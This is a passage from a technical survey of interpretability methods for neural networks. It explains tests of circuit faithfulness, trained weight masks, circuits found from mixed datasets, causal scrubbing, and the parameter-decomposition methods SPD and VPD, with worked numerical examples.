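A faithfulness of 87% is hard to judge without knowing how well other circuits would do. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's performance, contains all the information critical to the task, and is as small as possible. These properties correspond roughly to faithfulness, completeness and minimality. In each test, researchers reject a null hypothesis only if the measurements would be unlikely under it. One kind of test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits.

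Suppose the null hypothesis is that a circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits of its size. If the circuit beats all 50 random circuits we compare it with, the probability of this result under the null hypothesis is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so we can reject the hypothesis. If we compare it with only 10 and it beats them all, the probability could be as high as 35%, so we cannot reject it.

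Rejecting this null hypothesis shows only that the circuit performs unusually well for its size. Random circuits are also easy to outperform, because researchers who choose a circuit by attribution scores have already selected parts that affect the answer. The result does not rule out a second circuit that performs equally well, or show that the first has only one function.

### Learning which weights to keep

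Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead train a *mask* that keeps some of a network's weights and sets the rest to zero. They select weights instead of neurons because two functions can pass through the same neuron by way of different weights. The method works as follows:

1. Train the network on a whole task until it is nearly perfect, then freeze its weights.
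2. Choose a target function, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply.
3. Give each weight an adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight: σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). The probability starts at 0.9.
4. Draw several random masks using these probabilities and run the masked network on examples of the target function.
5. Adjust the numbers to reduce (error on the target function) + α·Σ lᵢ, and repeat from step 4.
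6. At the end, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

The sum in step 5 lowers every probability, so a mask keeps a weight only if the target function needs it. The masks keep or remove whole weights because fractional masks could rescale the weights and change what the network computes. If α is too low, masks keep unnecessary weights and different functions seem to share more weights than they do. If it is too high, masks remove weights the function needs. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the whole task and increasing α until accuracy started to fall, then reducing it slightly.

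They looked for two properties. *Specialisation* means that a network uses different modules for different functions. *Reuse* means that it uses the same module whenever it performs the same function.

### Two operations and two sums

The test of specialisation used networks that add or multiply two-digit numbers and keep the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same input and output units. The test of reuse used networks that compute two sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. A network with reusable modules could compute both sums with a single adder.

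Csordás and colleagues tried a feedforward network, which passes its input through a series of layers once, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. All the masks worked in isolation: each gave 100% accuracy on its own function and no more than 3% on the other. They then inverted the masks, removing the weights for one function and keeping all the others:

| Network | Function removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other function |
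|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | First sum | 2% | 100% |

Addition and multiplication each have a set of weights that can perform that operation alone but not the other. The two sets share so many weights, especially near the inputs and outputs, that removing one operation usually destroys the other. The weights are therefore only partly specialised, though testing each set only in isolation would have suggested a much cleaner separation.

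The two sums show the opposite pattern. The network performs the same operation twice but uses mostly different weights each time, so it seems to have learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether functions share weights depends more on whether they have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they are similar. They suggest that a single adder is hard to learn because the network would have to deliver both pairs of numbers to it in the same form and then send each answer to a different place.

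A control makes the lack of reuse more convincing. Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, which made the two sums identical within the hidden layers. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers, which shows that the method can find shared weights when they exist.

### Reuse in more complex tasks

The same lack of reuse appeared when networks learned to recognise handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. Each new scrambling was a new task, but a new first layer could have undone it and left the other layers unchanged, so nearly complete reuse was possible. The networks reused less than 20% of their weights as long as they had free ones. Csordás and colleagues could increase sharing by starting each mask with a preference for old weights, but this requires knowing in advance what the network should reuse.

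They also tested whether networks have general rules for combining words. They used SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the full range of commands, then trained masks on restricted sets. In one of these sets, "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs also appeared in combinations. If a network had a general rule for "twice", the masked network should still have handled "jump twice". Instead, accuracy on such combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action, so the network apparently used separate weights for "jump" in combinations.

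Similarly, in transformers trained on school mathematics, masks trained on easy problems did worse on hard ones, even though the same rules solved both.

Image classifiers showed more specialisation. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on small colour photographs with one class missing, which removed the weights that only this class needed. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60% in a small convolutional network and by as much as nearly 100% in a larger one, with only small losses on other classes. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the small network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

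This differs from the results of Hod and colleagues, whose clusters of neurons did not specialise in classes. But the methods identify different kinds of components. A mask is trained directly on the classes and can select individual weights across the whole network, whereas the clusters were formed by grouping neurons according to their wiring or activity.

### Does the mask find a module or make one?

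Training a mask can create an ability as well as reveal an existing part. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mask alone gave a network with random weights some ability to perform a task. The weights had never been trained, so the ability must have come from the mask.

To check whether their masks changed what the networks computed, they masked only the early or only the late layers. If the masked half had computed something new, the intact half should no longer have been able to work with it. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network on the two-sum task, perhaps because it combined several alternative pathways and the mask cut some of them in half.

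Another experiment suggests that such pathways exist. Csordás and colleagues inverted the masks only in the hidden layers of the two-sum networks and restored all the input and output weights. The networks then reached about 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights the researchers had removed. The network therefore contained other sets of weights that could do the sum besides the one the mask selected.

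Masks from repeated searches can still agree closely. For pairs of image classes in a small convolutional network, two masks shared 93% of the weights that at least one of them kept. Such agreement shows that the search is stable, but the network may still have an alternative that the search tends to miss.

### Subroutines within one task

Addition and multiplication are separate tasks, but a single task can also have several steps. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether networks perform such steps in separate parts. In one of its tasks, the network is given four images and must pick the one that breaks a rule. In the other three, one shape is inside another and touches it. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or it could learn only what correct images look like as a whole.

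The researchers trained a mask for each of the rule's two parts. For each mask, they compared accuracy on examples where the odd image breaks that mask's part of the rule with accuracy on examples where it breaks the other part.

difference = accuracy on the target step − accuracy on the other step

If the steps are modular, the difference should be positive when the subnetwork runs alone and negative when researchers remove it from the full network. A subnetwork that scores 95% on "inside" and 30% on "touching", for example, has a difference of 65 points.

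Lepori and colleagues ran this test on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and on BERT-Small, a language model. The image tasks combined the concepts "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. The language tasks involved grammatical agreement, such as matching a singular subject with a singular verb.

Lepori and colleagues ran the masked part alone and found a significant difference in all 16 combinations of network, task and step. When they removed the part instead, only 8 of the differences were significant at the 5% level. In ResNet50's task about number and touching, for instance, "touching" seemed to occupy a small separate part, while number was spread more widely through the network.

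The isolation result is partly a product of the training. Training optimizes a mask to keep the weights for one step and penalizes keeping any others, so we should expect the isolated part to do badly on the other step. Removing the part is a better test because the rest of the network has to keep working without further training. But this test isn't fully independent either, because Lepori and colleagues tried several settings for each mask and kept those for which removal separated the steps best on a validation set.

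They also applied the method to networks with random weights. For three of ResNet50's six combinations of task and step, the results did not differ significantly from those of the random networks, so these cases provide little evidence that training produced modules. The other three differed significantly, as did all the results for BERT-Small. Pretraining BERT-Small on ordinary text made the separation more consistent, but it did not clearly help the image networks.

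The labels on these steps may not describe exactly what each part does. In the language tasks, the subject was always the second word, so a part that appears to find the subject may only check the second word. Lepori and colleagues accept this possibility because they wanted to know how a network arranges several steps, not how it carries out each one.

These findings are compatible with the lack of reuse that Csordás and colleagues observed. A network could have a separate part that checks for "inside" and still learn the same check again elsewhere for a different task. Lepori and colleagues did not test whether a part found in one task could be used in another.

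### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

The tests so far start with a function researchers chose in advance. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) asked what happens when the chosen examples don't all depend on the same mechanism.

They used four tasks: identifying indirect objects, adding numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and *entity binding* (recalling which object is in which box). For each pair of tasks, they made three sets of 600 examples, one for each task alone and one split evenly between the two. They found a circuit for each set with EAP-IG, the attribution method described earlier, and kept the top 5% of connections. They measured faithfulness as Kisako and colleagues did, so a score of 1 meant the circuit did as well as the intact model.

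The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives faithfulness on the first task, then on the second.

| Tasks | Circuit from first task | Circuit from second task | Circuit from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, entity binding | 0.92, −0.17 | 0.12, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Addition, indirect objects | 0.92, 0.04 | 0.15, 1.06 | 0.92, 0.84 |
| Addition, sequences | 0.92, 0.34 | 0.55, 0.74 | 0.90, 0.73 |
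| Entity binding, indirect objects | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.29, 1.06 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| Entity binding, sequences | 0.60, 0.02 | −0.12, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| Indirect objects, sequences | 1.06, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.78 |

In the first row, neither task's circuit can do the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does both. All of the circuits contain 5% of the connections. Anyone who saw only the mixture circuit's two faithfulness scores might conclude that addition and entity binding share a mechanism.

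The mixed circuit's connections suggest otherwise. Of these, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Across all the pairs, models, methods and proportions that Rai and colleagues tried, the mixed circuit always included connections from both single-task circuits, and 88–99% of its connections came from at least one of them.

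This happens because the method averages attribution scores over all the examples. If a connection scores 1 on addition and 0 on entity binding, its average over an equal mixture of the two is 0.5, which ranks it above a connection that scores 0.2 on both. The most important connections for each task are therefore selected even if no example needs all of them.

The mixed circuit has enough connections for both tasks because the single-task circuits contain connections they don't need. It includes only 43% of the addition circuit's connections but scores just as well on addition, so a circuit can be faithful without being minimal.

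The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. The models included GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 Small when they ablated each connection directly instead of estimating its effect. It held for unequal mixtures too. In GPT-2 Small, the score on indirect-object examples reached 88% of their own circuit's score once they made up 30% of the data.

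Mixing is a risk but not inevitable. With a simpler attribution method, the pattern did not appear in two of nine cases. In one, the two tasks' circuits already worked partly on each other's task. In the other, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively represented only one task.

### Several mechanisms under one task name

Examples of what seems to be one task might depend on different mechanisms, even when the task isn't an obvious mixture like addition and entity binding. Rai and colleagues tested this with 32 variants of their four tasks. For example, they used two or three names in the indirect-object sentences, and asked for the first or eighth object in a list of boxes.

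One study compared 136 pairs of variants within the same task. A circuit failed to transfer if, on the other variant, it scored worse than that variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test examples could explain. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

One-way transfer may occur because one variant needs more steps, not because the mechanisms differ. In Llama, for example, one circuit handled sums of two and three numbers, while another handled only sums of two. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are better evidence of different mechanisms, but their circuits typically shared about 62% of their connections, so the mechanisms probably overlap.

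Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples before looking for circuits. Their method lists the connections with the highest attribution scores for each example, groups examples with similar lists, and finds a circuit for each group. When a dataset mixed different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task, even though the method did not use task labels.

Grouping worked less reliably within a task. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, it mostly separated the two variants. In four of these pairs, each group's circuit was faithful mainly to one variant, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups produced a boundary between the variants in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Its groups suggest where mechanisms differ, but each one needs a further test.

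### Why sufficiency does not show unity

The mixed circuits show that a component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being a single unit. The whole network is the extreme case, since it is perfectly faithful on every task it can do. Two unrelated circuits combined are also sufficient for both of their tasks. This differs from joining circuits to perform a new task, because no single example requires both circuits.

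A circuit that scores high on faithfulness across varied examples could be at least three things: one mechanism that handles all the examples, several mechanisms that handle different examples, or a mechanism with surplus parts. Minimality tests can remove the surplus parts, but they cannot distinguish the first two cases, because every part of a circuit that combines several mechanisms may be necessary for some of the examples.

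Lesions inside the component could help show whether it is a single mechanism or several. For the circuit that does both addition and entity binding, researchers could remove the connections that belong only to the addition circuit and, in a separate test, those that belong only to the entity-binding circuit. A double dissociation, in which each lesion mainly harms its own task, would show that the circuit contains at least two parts that can fail separately. If both lesions harmed both tasks about equally, the case for a single mechanism would be stronger. Rai and colleagues traced where the connections came from but did not report this test.

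## Evidence from varying everything outside the component

An isolation test gives the rest of the network one set of replacement values, and a component that passes with one set may fail with another. A stricter test varies the rest of the network in many ways. If the parts outside a component are irrelevant on some input, researchers should be able to remove any combination of them, completely or partly, without changing the output.

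### Two parts that cancel

Suppose an output is the sum of 3 from a component C, 5 from a part A and −5 from a part B.

| Share of A kept | Share of B kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
| all | all | 3 |
| none | none | 3 |
| none | all | −2 |
| all | none | 8 |
| half | all | 0.5 |

An isolation test that removes A and B together leaves the output at 3, so C alone seems to explain the output. But removing only A or only B changes the output a lot. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) requires every set of parts that includes the important ones to reproduce the output, so it would count both A and B as important on this input. With 20 supposedly irrelevant parts, there are about a million such sets, and an ordinary isolation test checks only one.

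Two parts can be important even when their effects add up to zero. If only C mattered, lesioning A would have no effect, but it does have one. The two effects might also fail to cancel on other inputs.

### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced an earlier test of this kind, *causal scrubbing*, in 2022. Researchers first write down a hypothesis about what information each part of the network carries and which parts don't matter. They then replace the parts' activations with ones from other inputs. Any input will do for a part that doesn't matter, but otherwise the new input must match the original on the information the part is supposed to carry. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do about as well as before, because every replacement preserves the relevant information.

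Suppose the hypothesis is that one group of heads in the indirect-object circuit passes on only which name appears twice. Then, for a sentence that repeats "John", replacing these heads' output with their output on any other sentence that repeats "John" should not reduce performance. If performance falls, the heads must pass on other information too. Causal scrubbing makes such replacements, so it varies the inside of the component as well as the outside, within the limits that the hypothesis allows.

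Swapping in values from other inputs doesn't necessarily detect parts that cancel. Suppose A contributes +5 on half of all inputs and −5 on the rest, and B always contributes the opposite. If both take their values from the same other input, they still cancel. If they take them from different inputs, their sum can be −10, 0 or 10, which can reveal the pair. If A is +5 and B is −5 on every input, no swap changes their contributions. Scaling each part up and down separately would detect the pair in all these cases.

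### From activations to pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition applies the stricter demand to a network's weights, and uses it to find components as well as to test them. Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. APD looks for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed on any one input. For each input, it estimates how much every component contributes, keeps the top k, and trains those to reproduce the network's output.

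In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list three problems with APD. Every component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred components take a hundred times the network's memory. Researchers have to choose k in advance, and APD finds the right components only for a narrow range of settings. APD also estimates each component's contribution from derivatives, and these estimates can be wrong in the same way as those from attribution patching.

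Their replacement, called SPD, splits each weight matrix into *rank-one* pieces. A rank-one matrix responds to only one direction of its input and produces output along only one direction. In the two-unit network with the extra connection, y1 = 2·h1 + 0.1·h2 and y2 = 3·h2. SPD could split these output weights into two pieces that add up to the original. One piece would add 2·h1 to y1, and the other would add 0.1·h2 to y1 and 3·h2 to y2. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which lets SPD separate computations in superposition.

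Each piece also has a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 on each input. SPD multiplies the piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.8, it lies between 0.8 and 1. In the example above, the second piece adds nothing when x2 = 0, so its importance on such an input should be 0. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, both pieces need an importance of 1.

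Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original network on an input and record its output.
2. Use a small auxiliary network to predict the importance of every piece on this input.
3. Draw a separate r for every piece and compute the masks.
4. Run the network with the masked pieces in place of its weights, once with all the matrices masked and once for each matrix on its own.
5. Adjust the pieces and the predictor to reduce the difference from the original output, the total importance, and the gap between the original weights and the sum of the pieces.

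Without the penalty on total importance, the predictor could give every piece an importance of 1, and training would never remove anything. The penalty should leave a piece with high importance only where random removal would damage the output. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

### SPD on small transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to text. The original predictor processes each position separately, so it would give both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" the same importance. They added a small attention layer so the predictor could use the surrounding tokens.

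The first model had two layers, each with one attention head and no MLP block. It read a random sequence in which a special token appeared twice, the second time at the end. It had to output the token that followed the special token's first appearance. To do this, the first layer had to mark that token, and the second layer had to find the marked token and copy it.

SPD recovered this two-step circuit. For five of the six weight matrices, it used a single piece, mostly at the positions where the circuit needs it. The sixth matrix carries the identity of the copied token, and SPD used 11 pieces for it, about five at a time. Christensen and Smith think one piece can't carry enough information to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed model reproduced the second layer's attention almost exactly, with a divergence of 0.002, but the first layer's less closely, with a divergence of 0.385.

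A decomposition of GPT-2 Small on just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", used 96 pieces in total. In the first MLP block, two pieces were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions for either athlete's pieces in the original model made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the other sentence. The model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the suppression affected the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

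Two sentences only weakly constrain a decomposition. Christensen and Smith point out that pieces that aren't needed for either sentence can take on new computation, so training could produce a smaller circuit that the original model doesn't contain. To make this less likely, they masked random subsets of the layers and left the original weights in the others. The lesions are better evidence because they changed the original model. But as Makelov and colleagues argued, editing one place in a model can change a fact that isn't stored there.

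### Searching for the worst combination

Random masks can miss the combinations that change the output most. Suppose 200 parts judged irrelevant each affect the output slightly, half of them by +0.05 and the other half by −0.05. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.2. Keeping every positive part and removing every negative one shifts it by 5, but random masks would almost never come close to this combination.

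Bushnaq and colleagues search for such combinations directly in VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), the successor to SPD. An optimiser adjusts the values of r, keeping them between 0 and 1, to make the masked network's output as different as possible from the original. Training then changes the pieces and their importances to reduce that difference. When the researchers trained without this search, they could find masks that made the network reproduce the original output worse than chance.

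VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Difference from the original output under random masks | Typical combinations of unimportant pieces should not matter |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same difference under the most damaging masks found | Unusual combinations should not matter either |
| Importance minimality | Importance values, added up over all pieces | Each input should need few pieces |
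| Frequency minimality | An extra charge for pieces that are important on many inputs | One piece should not do several unrelated jobs |
| Leftover penalty | Size of the gap between the original weights and the sum of the pieces | The pieces should account for all the weights |

VPD treats the leftover weights as one more component, whose importance is always 0. The masks can therefore remove any amount of the leftover, so it can't contain a computation that the output needs.

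Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some pieces, despite being rank-one, took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along the piece's input direction or against it. Splitting such a piece in two doesn't reduce the total importance, because one of the halves is still important wherever the whole was. Frequency minimality therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions, s, where a piece is important, roughly as s·log₂(1 + s). The penalty is about 4,484 for a piece that is important at 500 positions, but only about 3,986 in total for two pieces that are important at 250 positions each.

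### Why a lookup table fails

Bushnaq and colleagues use a spurious decomposition to show why removing all the unimportant components together is too weak a test. It has a separate component for each training input, which produces the right output on that input and is assigned an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One last component, which is never important, makes the sum equal to the original weights. With all the unimportant components removed, this decomposition still reproduces every output, using only one component per input. But it is a lookup table of the training data and doesn't describe how the network computes anything.

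The smallest possible network shows what goes wrong. Let y = 2x, with a single weight of 2, and let the training inputs be 1, 2 and 3. The lookup table has three components with a weight of 2 each, one per input, and a last component with a weight of −4. On the input x = 3, where the right answer is 6:

| Components left on | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 2 | 6 |
| All four | 2 | 6 |
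| Its own and the one for x = 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Its own and the last one | −2 | −6 |

Both extreme cases give the right answer. Any mask that scales the three unimportant components by the same amount also does, because their weights of 2, 2 and −4 cancel. Only masks that scale them by different amounts reveal the problem, as happened with A and B. A single component with a weight of 2 that is important on every input except 0 passes under every mask.

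The stricter demand also matters when combining explanations of single inputs into a more general one. Suppose one set of components explains the network's output on x = 1 and another explains its output on x = 2. If the components outside each set are irrelevant in any combination, the two sets together must give the right output on both inputs. The lookup table fails here too. Its components for 1 and 2 have a total weight of 4, which doubles both answers, so a general explanation built by combining the two would misdescribe the network.

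A milder form of the same fault can affect sparse features. A transcoder with more features may split one general feature into several narrow ones that each cover some of its inputs. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD more pieces to work with, the number it used did not grow in this way.

### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on ordinary text, and used VPD to decompose its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the weights that convert tokens to and from activations. Of the 38,912 pieces they started with, 9,972 were still live at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above 0 at each position, which is 2.1% of the live pieces, or about nine per matrix.

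The model's loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better. The last column of the table gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
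| Importance values as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces together almost match the original. Using only the pieces with an importance above 0 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. This loss is modest given how few of the pieces are used, but the model then performs only as well as it did early in training.

The third and fourth rows also show that the supposedly unimportant pieces have some effect. Loss is lower under random masks than when all the pieces with an importance above 0 are left intact. Random masks can only weaken those pieces, so the lower loss must come from the pieces with an importance of 0, which the masks leave partly on.

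Adversarial masks are a much harder test. The next table shows how far the output diverges from the original as the search for damaging masks runs for more steps. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

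After 20 search steps, the masked model still writes text that isn't complete nonsense. After 160, it does far worse than guessing, even though the search can never reduce a piece below its predicted importance. The decomposition therefore meets the requirement for typical combinations and for those a short search finds, but not for every combination.

This gap matters partly because the importance predictor is large enough that it could in principle influence the output by choosing which pieces to switch on, much as a trained mask can give abilities to a network with random weights. Judging by its dimensions, the predictor has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes. If the unimportant pieces could be on or off in any combination, choosing among them would have no effect. Since VPD meets this condition only approximately, the predictor's choices may still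 affect the output.

A comparison with transcoders shows the benefit of training under varied conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks with transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output. Some transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The first kind raised the loss by as little as 0.18 under their training conditions, but by 2.9 to 3.5 under the other conditions. The second kind raised it by as little as 0.32 under their training conditions, but by 1.6 to 2.2 under the others. VPD's pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every case. The best transcoders were more accurate than VPD's pieces under their training conditions, but they had learned to compensate for particular errors in the rest of the network.

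### One computation in several attention heads

A component that meets the stricter demand doesn't have to match an architectural part. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a common function of attention heads, moving information from the previous token to the current one. In their model, one head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Researchers would usually call it the "previous token head", but other heads in the layer also give that token a good deal of attention.

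A head decides where to look by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position. Both come from weight matrices, so once those matrices are split into pieces, the head's attention score is a sum over pairs of pieces:

score = Σ (strength of query piece) × (match between the two pieces at this distance) × (strength of key piece)

The pieces' strengths depend on the text, and the match depends on the weights and the distance between the two tokens. Researchers can therefore remove one pair's contribution and leave the others in place.

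One query piece and one key piece stood out, being important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions respectively. In several heads, they matched most strongly at short distances. Removing this query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect on average attention. Removing only the pair's contribution also eliminated the attention to recent tokens in the example texts.

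This is good evidence that a single pair of pieces directs the attention of several heads to recent tokens. Lesioning the "previous token head" would remove only part of this computation, along with anything else the head does. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the token they attend to, perhaps because together they can carry more information than one head could, though Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

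However, when combined with a different key piece, the query piece directs attention to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries further back in the text. It is therefore not a module for this job, and the pair is a better candidate than either piece. The ablations measured changes in attention, so they don't show which of the model's predictions depend on the pair, or whether other abilities survive without it.

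A rarer attention pattern shows why a piece's activity is a poor guide to its importance. Another query piece in the same layer responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only when the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". It mainly makes a head attend to that earlier word, so it has little effect without a matching key piece. Grouping pieces by activity alone would miss this condition.

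### Six pieces or 150

The choice of test can greatly change the size of a circuit. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways. In both searches, they kept the pieces fixed and adjusted only their importances, to leave as few pieces as possible. In one, they tested the prediction with each piece scaled by its importance, which removes all the unimportant pieces together. In the other, they tested it under random and adversarial masks.

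| Masks used in the search | Pieces left | "her", importances as masks | "her", random masks | "her", adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two simple pathways. Four carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The pathways still work when "lady" replaces "princess". This would be an excellent circuit by the standards of an ordinary isolation test.

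However, four steps of adversarial search were enough to reduce the probability of "her" to almost zero. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six pieces can raise the probability of "her" but can't suppress pathways that predict other words. This may also explain why the small circuit is more confident than the full model. Ablating everything else removes support for the other words, so part of the circuit's apparent performance comes from the ablation. Using random masks in the search produced a circuit of 14 pieces that failed the adversarial test just as badly.

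The six pieces correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main pathways among the 150, so they still appear to play a part in the full computation, and the explanation they give is more incomplete than false. For "The prince lost his crown", the search under adversarial masks left 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear in the princess circuit at the same positions. The six-piece circuit for the prince sentence predicts "his" even after "princess", which suggests that the model uses the male pronoun by default.

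Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the earlier work that selects a part of the network by removing everything else, which would include the trained masks of Csordás and colleagues and of Lepori and colleagues. The argument is plausible, but the princess example doesn't show how badly those masks would do, because the masks selected whole weights over many examples. The larger circuit isn't complete either, since its probability for "her" falls below the original model's under adversarial masks. It is also much harder to understand because it has 150 pieces, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced only its main pathways.

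### How much robustness to demand

A network could fail the adversarial test even if its decomposition were right. In the example with 200 tiny effects, each part could belong to a circuit that is idle on this input and adds only a little noise. The noise normally cancels, so it seems reasonable to leave these circuits out of the explanation. But an unrestricted search can keep all the positive noise and remove all the negative noise, which would make every idle circuit count as important.

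Bushnaq and colleagues try to separate such accidents from real faults by requiring the search to use the same values of r for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. Random noise differs between texts, so a combination of values that exploits the noise in one text should have little effect on the others. A lookup table would still fail, because leaving the wrong components on disrupts many inputs at once. During training, they approximate this constraint by carrying the values of r over from one batch to the next.

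It is still unclear how many steps of search a good decomposition should survive. The divergence of 40.2 could come from faults in the decomposition, from noise, or from both. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer, though they suspect much greater robustness is possible. They suggest letting the intended use decide how much robustness is needed. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology will remove the pieces that are important in texts about biology. The decomposition then needs to be robust to that removal on other texts, and the removed pieces are unlikely to match the noise in many of them by chance.

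This is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it makes the result depend on which edits researchers plan. It is also weaker than the original demand, because a set of pieces could be safe to remove in every planned edit and still interact with the rest of the network in ways that an unplanned edit would reveal.

### Interactions and groups of pieces

Finding a robust set of pieces isn't enough to show how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues connect the pieces with attributions, which estimate how strongly one piece influences another on a particular input. Suppose a neuron receives a from one piece and b from another, and outputs a + b − 1 if this is positive and 0 otherwise. When a and b are both 1, the output is 1, and attribution gives each piece a score of 1. Nobody could tell from these scores that the neuron needs both inputs, or compute the model's output from a graph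 of them without the model itself.

The interactions might be simple. Unrelated circuits in the same MLP block would disrupt each other if they interacted strongly, so training should discourage this. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how often two pieces make large contributions to the same neurons at the same position. These measurements form a matrix much like Simon's, with pieces in place of cubicles. The first results suggest that the interactions are simpler than the worst case, but Bushnaq and colleagues describe the evidence as far from definitive. Pieces active at almost every position would probably interact with nearly everything.

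It is also unclear which pieces belong together. Each rank-one piece lies in a single weight matrix, while a mechanism such as attention to the previous token needs pieces from several. To form full components, Bushnaq and colleagues start with each piece in its own group and repeatedly merge groups to reduce

Σ sᵢ·(log₂ k + α·rᵢ), summed over the groups i

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions where group i is important, and rᵢ is roughly the number of pieces in it. The first term measures the information needed to name the groups that each position uses, and favours merging pieces that are usually important together. The second measures the information needed to describe those groups' contents, and discourages large groups.

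The groups depend on the constant α, which sets the balance between the two costs. With 10,000 groups and α = 20, two equally frequent pieces merge if one is important at more than about 75% of the positions where the other is. A larger α requires a closer match. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the resulting groups, because they found most single pieces already interpretable. The method also compares importances only at the same position, so it could miss the connection between a query piece at one token and a key piece at another.

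Grouping can change which pieces pass the test. If A and B, which contribute +5 and −5, belonged to one component, a mask would scale them together and the output would stay at 3. VPD masks pieces separately during training and groups them only afterwards, so it may count pieces as important that would be irrelevant as a group. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice, and suggest that future methods could form groups during training.

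## Evidence from reuse and recombination

An isolation test shows what a component can do in the task where researchers found it. A module should also do the same job in a different task, and researchers should be able to predict the effect of joining two modules from what each does alone.

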